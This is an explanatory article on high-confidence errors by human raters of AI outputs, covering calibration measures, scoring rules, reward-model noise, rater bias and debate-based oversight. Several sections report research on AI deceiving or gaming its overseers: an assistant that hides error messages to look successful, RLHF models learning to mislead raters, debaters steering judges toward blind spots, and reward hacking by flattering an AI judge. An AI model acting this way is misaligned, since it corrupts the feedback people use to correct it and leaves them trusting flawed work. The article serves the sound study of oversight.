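# High-confidence errors by human raters judging fluent AI outputs

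## What a confident rating error is and how it is measured

A rater is a person who grades the outputs of an AI system, either to train the system or to evaluate it. A high-confidence error is a wrong verdict that the rater states with confidence above a set threshold, such as 90%. These errors matter for AI oversight, the work of checking and correcting what AI systems do, because people seldom recheck a confident verdict. Whether they do more harm than less confident errors depends on how often raters are wrong, how confident they are when they are wrong, and what happens to the error afterwards. The first two can be measured, but the published figures are easy to misread.

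### Who rates AI outputs, and what the ratings are for

Many raters work online for hourly or piecework pay. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork to check answers about long passages. They had three minutes per answer, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering checked programs, with ten minutes for each. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) began with 30 people from an annotation platform and kept 21 after a test phase, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts.

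The best-known use of ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them and use it in the raters' place. Raters see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model assigns each output a number r, and developers fit those numbers to the raters' choices with a formula that appears in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025):

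P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and an output whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% probability. Developers then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher predicted rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions that they can also use the reward model to filter training data. The standard fit uses only which output the rater picked, so a choice made with complete certainty counts the same as one made on a hunch.

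Ratings serve other purposes too. On the public website Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, read two models' outputs and mark the better one. Developers cite the results when they compare models. An employee who reads an AI-written program and approves it is also a rater, although the approval isn't used to train a model.

Wen and colleagues distinguish whether an output is correct, what a rater with limited time reports about it, and what a reward model predicts that raters would report. Because the reward model learns from raters' reports, it inherits their weaknesses. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model merely to sound truthful.

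### Why a wrong answer can read as well as a right one

Fluency is how easily a text reads, whether or not it is true. A language model builds an answer piece by piece as a plausible continuation of the preceding text, and its false claims have the same good grammar and orderly layout as its true ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) offer two hypotheses for why models explain wrong answers so confidently. The first is that a model that has already committed to an answer may then generate text that makes the answer likely, which produces an assertive justification. The second is that RLHF may be responsible, because people prefer long, detailed explanations and training on their preferences produces more of them, even when the model's internal probability for the answer is low.

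Confident errors also depend on how people check the output. In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and did not try complex inputs such as very large numbers. The benchmark the problems came from has an average of 34 tests per problem. A program that works on small inputs but fails on large ones will pass simple tests like these, which gives the rater some reason to feel confident.

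### False approvals, false rejections and two different shares

Suppose a rater must say whether an output is correct. Accepting a wrong output is a false approval, and rejecting a correct one is a false rejection. The table below gives invented figures for 1,000 ratings, 700 of correct outputs and 300 of wrong ones. The threshold for a confident verdict is 90%.

| Verdict | Confidence 90% or more | Confidence below 90% | All |
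|---|---|---|---|
| Right output approved | 640 | 48 | 688 |
| Wrong output rejected | 215 | 37 | 252 |
| Wrong output approved (false approval) | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Right output rejected (false rejection) | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| All | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The raters are wrong 60 times in 1,000, an error rate of 6%. Their false approval rate is higher, at 16%, because it is calculated only over the 300 wrong outputs, of which they approve 48.

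Of the 900 confident verdicts, 45 are wrong, so the error rate among confident verdicts is 5%. Those 45 are among 60 wrong verdicts in all, so the confident share of errors is 75%. Confidence is a fair guide to accuracy, since doubtful verdicts are wrong three times as often as confident ones. But a manager who rechecks only the doubtful verdicts will find 15 errors and miss the other 45.

A short identity connects the two figures:

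confident share of errors = (error rate among confident verdicts × share of verdicts that are confident) / overall error rate

The confident share of errors here is 0.05 × 0.90 / 0.06 = 0.75. It is high mainly because these raters are confident 90% of the time. Very cautious raters can produce the opposite pattern. If they give only 20 confident verdicts in 1,000, get 8 of those wrong, and make 400 errors in all, then 40% of their confident verdicts are wrong but only 2% of their errors are confident.

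The measure reported tends to depend on the study's design. Michael and colleagues ran debates, in which two advocates argue for opposing answers before a judge, and found that verdicts stated at 95% confidence or more were right 88% of the time. The error rate among these confident verdicts was therefore 12%, not far below the 16% for all verdicts in those debates. Wen and colleagues instead plot how raters' confidence is distributed over the wrong outputs, which shows how confident raters were when they approved wrong outputs but not how often a confident verdict is wrong. The figures from Khan and colleagues can be used to convert an error rate among confident verdicts into the share of all errors that were confident. When they dropped every verdict under 75% confidence in one form of debate, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Accuracy over all debate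 verdicts was 88%, so errors made at 75% confidence or above came to about 0.06 × 0.65 / 0.12, or roughly a third of all errors.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a rater's stated confidence matches the share of their verdicts that are right. Of the verdicts a well-calibrated rater gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Discrimination is how well a rater's confidence separates their right verdicts from their wrong ones.

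*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives an example that shows the difference between calibration and discrimination. A person answers general-knowledge questions and gets 60% right. She states 90% confidence for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one. Her calibration is poor, because her confidence averages 86% when only 60% of her answers are right. Her discrimination is perfect, because her stated confidence always distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones. A second person who also gets 60% right, but states 60% confidence for every answer, has perfect calibration and no discrimination. An overseer would much prefer to work with the overconfident person, because a simple correction (read 90% as right, 80% as wrong) makes her ratings flawless, while no such correction can show which of the second person's answers are right.

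The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the verdicts into M bins by stated confidence, for instance 50–60%, 60–70% and so on, and take the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of verdicts in bin m, N is the total number of verdicts, confₘ is the mean confidence in the bin, and accₘ is the share of its verdicts that are right. An ECE of zero is perfect. Steyvers and colleagues point out that the absolute value hides direction, so overconfidence and underconfidence give the same figure. Averaging over bins can also hide poor calibration at high confidence. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges had their lowest final ECE, 0.11, in debates between human advocates. But a plot over all rounds of those debates showed that the judges tended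 to be underconfident below 90% and overconfident above it, the range that matters for high-confidence errors.

A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly drawn right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Fleming and Lau's overconfident subject has an AUC of 1, while the person who always states 60% has an AUC of 0.5.

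Suppose the raters in the table of 1,000 ratings stated 95% confidence for every confident verdict and 70% for every other verdict. The confident verdicts are right 95% of the time and the doubtful ones 85% of the time. The ECE is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015, which is excellent, but the AUC is about 0.58, only a little above chance. Raters can therefore be well calibrated even when three out of four of their errors are confident, because a calibrated 95% still means one error in twenty, and they state 95% for most of their ratings.

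### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950 for checking forecasts, rolls calibration and discrimination into one number. Let p be the probability that the rater gives for being right and let c be 1 if the verdict turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − c)²

Zero is perfect and lower is better. The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the rater placed on what turned out to be true. As a penalty it is −ln(p) for a right verdict and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A single wrong verdict costs the following:

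| Confidence in the wrong verdict | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty (natural log) | Logarithmic penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 6.64 |

When a verdict is wrong, raising the stated confidence from 90% to 99% increases the Brier penalty by about a fifth but doubles the logarithmic penalty. The Brier penalty can never exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit and is infinite at 100% confidence. Choosing a score therefore means deciding how much more to penalize near-certain errors than merely confident ones, and mathematics alone can't determine which choice suits the oversight of AI.

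The Brier score splits into two parts. Group the verdicts by the confidence pₖ that the rater stated, and let aₖ be the share of right verdicts in group k. In the form that *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives,

Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ / N)(pₖ − aₖ)² + Σₖ (nₖ / N) aₖ(1 − aₖ)

The left sum is the calibration loss, and the right sum is the refinement loss. The refinement loss reflects discrimination because it falls as the groups get closer to being all correct or all wrong. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that a split of this kind exists for every proper scoring rule.

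For the 1,000 ratings, the calibration loss is 0.002 and the refinement loss is 0.056, which add up to a Brier score of 0.058. The score is this close to zero mostly because the raters are right 94% of the time. A rater who always states the overall success rate q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which *PredictaBoard* (2025) uses to explain why the scale of the score shifts from task to task. With q = 0.94 this is 0.056, slightly better than the score of the raters in the table, although a constant 94% doesn't help anyone choose which verdicts to recheck. Fleming and Lau's subject also scores worse, at 0.262, than the person who always states 60%, who scores 0.240. An overseer therefore cannot tell from a Brier score alone whether confidence is useful for finding errors.

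### What makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule is proper if people maximize their expected score by stating what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected score of a person who states P and believes Q. A proper rule satisfies S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and it is strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q.

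For the Brier score a line of algebra proves it. A rater who believes the verdict has probability q of being right, and who states p, expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The rater cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. Under the logarithmic score, stating P instead of the true belief Q lowers the expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they are the same. Michael and colleagues use this fact to prove that their own rule is strictly proper. Their rule gives a judge log₂ of the probability placed on the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round of argument.

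A scoring rule that sets the reward equal to the probability placed on the truth encourages raters to overstate their confidence. A rater who is 70% sure expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%. Under this linear rule, everyone with a belief above 50% does best to report 100%.

Real pay schemes can have the same fault. Wen and colleagues paid raters who checked programs $9 for a right verdict at full confidence and $4 for a right one at 75%. A wrong verdict earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%, and choosing "unsure" earned $2. A rater who had no idea and flipped a coin would therefore average $5 by claiming full confidence, $3 by claiming 75%, and $2 by admitting ignorance. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage answers of 50%. They state that the scheme is not a proper scoring rule and advise against treating the labels as true probabilities.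 For checking answers about passages, they paid $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence, so raters had no financial reason to exaggerate their confidence or to report it carefully. The difference between two AI models under the same pay scheme is still informative, but the share of "100% sure" verdicts on programs is much less informative on its own.

### Collecting confidence, and comparing studies

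The most direct way to measure confidence is to ask for a probability, with a slider or a box for a number. Michael and colleagues had judges enter a probability for each of two answers and showed them what they would score if either proved right. Khan and colleagues also asked for probabilities but limited them to the range from 5% to 95%, so no judge could report being 99% sure. Wen and colleagues offered five options: 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. Other researchers use a seven-point scale with labels at the ends, such as "not at all confident" and "extremely confident". Others let people bet on their verdicts and infer confidence from the stake, though the stake also depends on a person's willingness to take risks.

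A 90% confidence threshold means something different on each of these scales. On the five-step scale, only the end points pass it, so a rater who feels 90% sure must round up to certainty or down to 75%. On a scale capped at 95%, only ratings between 90% and 95% pass. A "6" on a seven-point scale has no fixed equivalent as a percentage. Fleming and Lau remark that a rating of "4" means little outside its own experiment, whereas anyone can check a stated confidence of 0.7 against how often the verdicts are right.

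Steyvers and colleagues also asked participants a different question, namely how likely the AI's answer was to be right. Someone who replies "10%" has little confidence in the answer but is quite confident in rejecting it. The AUC in that study therefore measures how well people's trust separates right AI answers from wrong ones. It was about 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own internal probabilities. The AUC for the table of 1,000 ratings, 0.58, measures how well confidence separates a rater's right verdicts from wrong ones. Because the two AUCs measure different things, the similarity between 0.58 and 0.59 is not meaningful.

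Terms and scoring conventions also vary between papers. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, "resolution" is a correlation between confidence and accuracy, and "discrimination" is the difference between mean confidence on right and on wrong responses. Gneiting and Raftery define the Brier score as a reward to maximise and sum it over all outcomes, so for a yes-or-no question their figures are twice those in the table of penalties, with the opposite sign. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work uses the convention in which lower is better.

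Difficulty is harder to correct for than notation. Fleming and Lau explain that the same person will appear to discriminate better on an easy task than on a hard one. The Brier score also changes with the success rate. Gneiting and Raftery hold that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of cases. By that standard, the safest comparisons are between conditions of a single experiment that use the same questions, scale and pay.

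## Why confident errors may do more harm than doubtful ones

A confident error and a doubtful error are both wrong verdicts, so any difference in harm arises later, when people choose which verdicts to recheck, use them to train a model, or combine them with other raters' verdicts.

### Rechecking only the doubtful verdicts

Checking every rating twice is expensive. A cheaper policy is escalation, which means sending a rating to a second, usually costlier, check. Suppose an overseer escalates every doubtful verdict and no confident one, and the second check catches a share c of the errors that reach it. Let h be the confident share of all errors. Every confident error survives, and so does a share 1 − c of the doubtful errors. Among the errors that survive, the confident share is therefore

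h / (h + (1 − h)(1 − c))

If raters make 60 doubtful errors and 20 confident ones, and c = 80%, the second check removes 48 of the doubtful errors. That leaves 12 doubtful errors and all 20 confident ones, so the share of errors that are confident rises from 25% to 62.5%.

The two groups of survivors are equal when h = (1 − h)(1 − c), which gives a break-even point of

h = (1 − c) / (2 − c)

Above that value of h, most surviving errors are confident. The better the second check, the lower the break-even point:

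| Doubtful errors caught (c) | Break-even h | Survivors of 60 doubtful errors | Survivors of 20 confident errors | Confident share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| 50% | 33% | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| 80% | 17% | 12 | 20 | 62.5% |
| 95% | 5% | 3 | 20 | 87% |

In the model, a confident error is 1 / (1 − c) times as likely to survive as a doubtful one, whatever the value of h. When c is 80%, it is five times as likely. Whether confident errors also do more harm in total depends on h.

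Neither claim means that escalating doubtful verdicts is a mistake. In the invented table of 1,000 ratings, rechecking a doubtful verdict was three times as likely to find an error as rechecking a confident one. Most of the errors left after escalation are confident ones, partly because escalation catches the doubtful ones.

Whether the measured values of h exceed the break-even point depends on c. In the debates of Khan and colleagues, h was about a third at a threshold of 75% confidence, so confident errors would dominate if the second check caught at least a little over half of the doubtful ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for human judges that imply an h of about 18% for confidence of 85 or more on a scale of 0 to 100. With that h, the second check would have to catch more than 78% of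 doubtful errors for confident ones to dominate.

Such a high catch rate is a strong assumption. A second rater who reads the same fluent output may make the same mistake. Some tasks also lack any reliable checker. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that human approval does not indicate correctness on research tasks without clear criteria of success. If c is close to zero, escalation catches few doubtful errors, so they survive about as often as confident ones.

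### Random errors in training labels

In training, a wrong verdict becomes a wrong label. The effect follows from the formula for fitting a reward model. Suppose raters would prefer A with probability p, but a share ε of the labels flips at random, whatever the outputs look like. The labels then favour A with probability

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

and a little rearranging gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

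As long as ε is below 50%, p′ stays on the same side of 50% as p, so the reward model still ranks A and B in the right order, but the difference between their rewards shrinks. A difference of 2, which corresponds to p = 88%, falls to 1.4 with 10% of labels flipped, to 1.0 with 20% and to 0.3 with 40%.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves robustness for any flip rate below 50%, provided that developers train the reward model with a symmetric loss function. The proof also covers raters whose flip rate depends on which output comes first, because randomly swapping the order of the two outputs turns this bias into ordinary random noise.

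Experimental results are mostly consistent with the algebra. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Reward still followed the same mathematical trend as with clean labels, although the theory predicts that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend appears. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random label noise scored 0.804 on the benchmark RewardBench, close to its score without added noise. (That paper also reports robustness to "systematic" noise, but it uses the term for miscalibrated ratings, not for errors that favour some feature of the output.) *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) gives the same explanation as the algebra, which is that noise lowers the reward model's predicted probabilities, but a pair still counts as correctly ranked as long as the probability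 stays above 0.5.

Random errors still do some damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped labels in a public set of human preferences and trained two reward models on the result. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average reward difference in the smaller model, and halving it in the larger one took 33%. The algebra gives 20% for a difference of 2 and 25% for very small differences, so the measurements are in the expected region. Noise also made reward depend more on length. The correlation between an output's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped, at which point the labels carried no information.

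### Errors that follow a feature of the output

A systematic error is one that many raters make in the same direction because of some feature of the output. Suppose raters give an output extra credit b for an assertive tone. Let f be 1 for an assertive output and 0 for any other. Then

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b(f(A) − f(B)))

When raters favor an assertive tone, a reward model fits their choices exactly by learning r + b·f, where r is the true reward and b·f is a bonus for tone. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of this bonus more precise but doesn't remove it. For example, output A may be right but hedged, while output B is wrong but assertive. If A's true reward is higher by 1 and B's tone bonus is higher by 1.5, the model scores B higher by 0.5. Shuffling the order of the outputs doesn't help, because each output keeps its tone.

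Training then shifts the model towards the assertive answers that earn the bonus, b. In the usual form of RLHF, developers maximise the predicted reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the starting model. Under this objective, the optimal model's odds of giving an assertive version of an answer rather than an equally good plain one are e^(b/β) times the starting model's odds. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example of a bias that moves a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.53, which corresponds to a bonus of only 0.12. But with β = 0.1, even starting odds become 3.3 to 1, so the trained model chooses the assertive version 77% of the time. Random flips don't create a bonus for any particular feature.

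*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) takes a similar approach to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the truth. It proves that if a reward model is flexible enough to match the labellers' choices, one statistic of those choices determines whether the learned reward favours agreement. It also gives the condition under which optimising for that reward amplifies sycophancy.

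Two empirical papers show reward models learning or amplifying such biases. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model learned to give positive weight to sycophancy from labels an AI labeller produced under a written constitution that discourages it. The remedy tried there was to forbid positive weights on undesirable behaviours, which works only for behaviours someone has thought to list. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on pairs of outputs that isolate a superficial feature. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, so a reward model can be more biased than the people it is trained to imitate.

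### When confidence changes what a model learns

The standard fit doesn't use the raters' confidence, so confidence doesn't appear in this algebra. Confident errors do more harm in training only if they are more often systematic than doubtful ones, or if developers give confident labels more weight.

Confident errors may be more systematic than doubtful ones, because an assertive, well-organised wrong answer may both persuade raters to approve it and make them feel sure. A rater who can't tell two outputs apart may just guess, and guesses tend to cancel out. But raters can also share a weakly held bias, so experiments are needed to test whether confidence and systematic error go together. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision and consider the psychology of these judgements strikingly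 under-examined.

Weighting labels by confidence can make a tolerable error harmful. For example, raters might label 100 pairs that each contain a right, hedged output and a wrong, assertive one. They pick the right output 60 times, at 60% confidence, and the wrong one 40 times, at 95% confidence. The right output wins by 60 to 40 if all labels count equally, but the wrong one wins by 38 to 36 if they are weighted by confidence. Discarding every label below 90% confidence is even worse, because only the 40 errors remain.

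The same weighting helps if raters are reliably more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists whether it improves training in practice as an open question. The agenda distinguishes giving less weight to a rater's unsure choices from giving less weight to raters whose confidence is badly calibrated. Only the second approach could remove the fault in the example, and it requires measuring calibration on some questions with known answers.

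### Pooling several raters' verdicts

Developers can also ask several raters about the same output and take a majority vote. If three raters err independently, each 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. With five raters this falls to 6%. But suppose an assertive tone misleads each rater 60% of the time on certain outputs. The majority is then wrong on 65% of those outputs with three raters and 68% with five, so adding raters makes the result worse.

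Many pooling methods give more weight to confident raters. If raters are independent and well calibrated, the best weight for a vote at confidence p is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A vote at 60% confidence then has a weight of 0.41 and a vote at 99% has a weight of 4.60, so one mistaken rater at 99% outweighs eleven correct raters at 60%. Weighting each vote by p itself is much safer, because two correct raters at 60% can outvote the mistaken one, but it makes less use of a confident rater who knows the answer.

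Weighting votes by confidence does the most harm when a few raters are very sure and wrong. But it does not necessarily do harm overall. Among the group methods that Carro and colleagues tried with human judges, confidence-weighted voting was the most accurate.

Random errors tend to make raters disagree, and a developer can send disagreements to a second check. But when a feature of the output misleads nearly all the raters, they mostly agree on the wrong answer. If they are also confident, neither their votes nor their stated confidence will give the developer a reason to check again.

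### Raters who see only part of what happened

Formal work on mistaken raters attributes most of the harm to errors with a consistent direction, which raters can make without being confident. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only part of what an AI agent did. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers whichever course of events has the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it learns how good each course of events looks to the rater, which can differ from how good it is.

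Their main example is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving the computer untouched is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. A rater who sees a log without errors thinks it 80% likely that the assistant changed nothing and 20% likely that it hid a failure, so the log's expected value is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. The rater therefore prefers this log to one with a visible error, and the reward model learns to rank a hidden failure above a visible one.

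Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a course of events as the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the reverse. In the example, the hidden failure has an overestimation error of 4.8. Averaged over everything a model does,

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

The model that looks best to the rater has at least as high an apparent value as the model that is truly best, and at most as high a true value. Unless the two models tie on both counts, apparent value minus true value must be larger for the model that looks best. That model therefore has more overestimation error, less underestimation error, or both. Lang and colleagues call the resulting failures deceptive inflation, in which the model appears to perform better than it does, and overjustification, in which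 it gives up some true value to make a good impression, for instance by cluttering its output with verbose logs. Their theorem assumes that comparison data is unlimited and that the same events always look the same to the rater.

When a correct output is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a rater who is certain of every verdict has an average overestimation error equal to the share of outputs that are wrong but approved. The theorem also applies when the rater is uncertain. In the example, the rater allows a 20% chance that the assistant hid something, and training still rewards the hiding.

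The rater's calibration may also get worse as the model trains. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true value would match if the rater knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly from it. Before training, a rater might be right to believe that 80% of clean logs are harmless. As the model learns to hide failures, that share falls, and a rater who still says 80% becomes overconfident. A calibration test on the old model's outputs would not reveal the overconfidence.

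If developers knew a rater's beliefs, they could sometimes correct for what the rater cannot see and recover the true values from the same comparisons. Small experiments by Lang and colleagues suggest that this can improve performance. In other realistic cases, several sets of values would explain the comparisons equally well.

### Debaters who steer towards judges' errors

Debate is meant to help people supervise systems that know more than they do, but systematic errors by judges weaken it. In his 2025 UK AISI post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving models oversight as a large computation that can put small questions to a human. Asking a question enough times overcomes random errors. Repetition doesn't help when the human is reliably wrong about a question, so the computation must reach its answer through other questions.

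Irving proposes assuming that humans are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, without knowing which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may overwrite the human's answers on at most a share ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

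The weakness is in the words "a share of questions". Humans may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters learn to ask mostly questions from that 1%. The error rate on ordinary questions is then a poor predictor of the error rate in debates. A commenter on the post also objected that no one can measure ε on questions with no known answer. Irving replied that bigger teams, more expertise and more time would provide a partial check in some cases.

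Irving's model doesn't include confidence, but confidence bears on one of its assumptions. The model concerns errors in unknown places, and Irving hopes to deal with errors in known places by other means. A judge's doubt gives some indication of where an error might be. Confident errors come with no such indication, so ε mainly has to cover those.

In the February 2026 talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris sketched an analysis in which debaters steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots. Voudouris proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy. Juries help when the jurors' errors are fairly independent, but pooling their judgments can amplify a bias they share, as in the voting example. According to Carro and colleagues, a paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata develops this case under the name "judge hacking" and stresses the worst claims a debater could steer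 towards, rather than the average claim. By that standard, a low average rate of confident error would offer little reassurance.

Human judges do have weaknesses of this kind. In some debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater was given arguments designed to exploit a cognitive bias, and judges chose that debater in 121 of 196 cases (62%). Judges directly alluded to the bias in only 13 of 194 written explanations, and those who did chose that debater about as often as the others. The few judges who looked for inconsistencies in the debaters' stories did better, choosing that debater in 2 of 8 cases.

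There is also evidence that debate can reduce the exploitation of judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces the human rater, using mathematics problems with known answers. A single model trained directly on the judge's rewards learned to win approval without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. Its tricks included impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced". Training with an opponent reduced reward hacking, and an extra rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge, but the judge's verdicts still became less reliable as training went on. Because the judge was an AI, these results don't establish how well an opponent protects a confident human from being misled.

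### How doubtful errors could do more harm

Doubtful errors may be far more numerous than confident ones. The cautious raters described earlier made 400 errors in 1,000 verdicts, only 8 of them confident. A second check that catches 80% of the 392 doubtful errors leaves about 78, nearly ten times the number of confident errors. These raters also gave 980 doubtful verdicts, so escalating them all would mean checking almost everything twice. If the budget covered only half of those verdicts, chosen at random, the check would catch 40% of the doubtful errors and about 235 would remain.

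Stakes matter as well. If a doubtful error does k times as much harm as a confident one on average, the break-even point becomes

h = k(1 − c) / (1 + k(1 − c))

With c = 80% and k = 5, it rises from 17% to 50%. In the example with 60 doubtful and 20 confident errors, the 12 remaining doubtful errors would then do three times as much harm as the 20 confident ones.

It isn't obvious whether k should be above or below 1. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates raters who mislabel pairs more often when the two outputs are close in quality. At the default setting, they mislabel 45% of pairs whose rewards differ by 0.2 and 5% of pairs whose rewards differ by 3. If raters feel doubt mainly about close pairs, most doubtful errors swap two outputs of nearly equal value and do little harm. But raters also feel doubt when they can't follow a long proof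 or an unfamiliar program, and in those cases one output may be far better than the other. On the research tasks that *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* discusses, one undetected error could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned AI.

Finally, a shared error can do harm at any level of confidence. A bias that moves preferences from 0.50 to 0.53 leaves every rater close to undecided, but training can turn it into a strong habit if the penalty for departing from the starting model is weak enough. Sending those doubtful verdicts to second checkers would help only if the checkers were free of the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that such biases can be correlated across raters who share conditions and exposure, so a second checker from the same pool, working under the same conditions, may well have the same bias.

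## Experiments that vary how an answer is worded or explained

A shared bias among raters towards some feature of an output, such as an assertive tone, can harm training even when the raters feel unsure. To find out whether such features also make people more confident, researchers vary the form of the answers and compare how people respond. Some researchers ask people how confident they are in their own verdict. Others ask how likely the AI's answer is to be right, which measures trust in the answer. Many only count how often people go along with the AI, which doesn't measure confidence because people also accept answers they doubt. Trust is more informative than agreement because someone who thinks a wrong answer is 95% likely to be right would presumably approve it with 95% confidence.

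### Ease of reading and judged truth

Fluency can affect judgments of truth even when it carries no information. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read against a white background. People judged the harder-to-read statements true at about chance level, and the easier-to-read ones true more often.

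Later experiments suggest that people learn to treat ease of processing as a sign of truth and can unlearn it. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Christian Unkelbach gave people practice in which easily processed statements tended to be false, and afterwards they judged such statements true less often. In *Discrepant Fluency Increases Subjective Truth* (2008), Jochim Hansen, Alice Dechêne and Michaela Wänke found that easy-to-read statements seemed truer mainly when the statements before them were harder to read.

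Language models write nearly everything in clear prose, so raters seldom see that contrast. Wrong answers read as easily as right ones, so any remaining effect may raise approval in general but doesn't help raters tell good answers from bad ones. Experiments with AI outputs mostly vary other features, such as assertiveness, length or the presence of an explanation. People may have good reason to respond to these features, since a person who sounds sure or gives detailed reasons often knows more.

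### Assertive wording and missed factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Except in a baseline set, hidden instructions told the models to sound either cautious and unfamiliar with the topic or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers then marked which types of error each output contained. The researchers also marked 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate the true error rate.

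The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors at every level of assertiveness. The rate they reported was below the researchers' by 5.3 percentage points for cautious outputs, 16.2 for baseline outputs and 22.3 for assertive ones. They also under-reported outputs that misrepresented the request, by 7.9, 10.6 and 16.9 points respectively.

These are gaps between overall rates, so they don't show exactly how many errors the crowdworkers missed. The instructions also changed what the models claimed. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, and the researchers found fewer factual errors in them than in the baseline outputs, but the crowdworkers reported more. The gap may therefore be smaller for cautious outputs partly because the hesitant tone made crowdworkers suspicious, not because they detected errors better.

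Difficult language didn't have the same effect. Some models were told to use long words and technical terms, or to write as if for a child. The crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors hardly differed between the two styles. If ease of reading were the main influence on their judgments, they should have found the simple texts more accurate.

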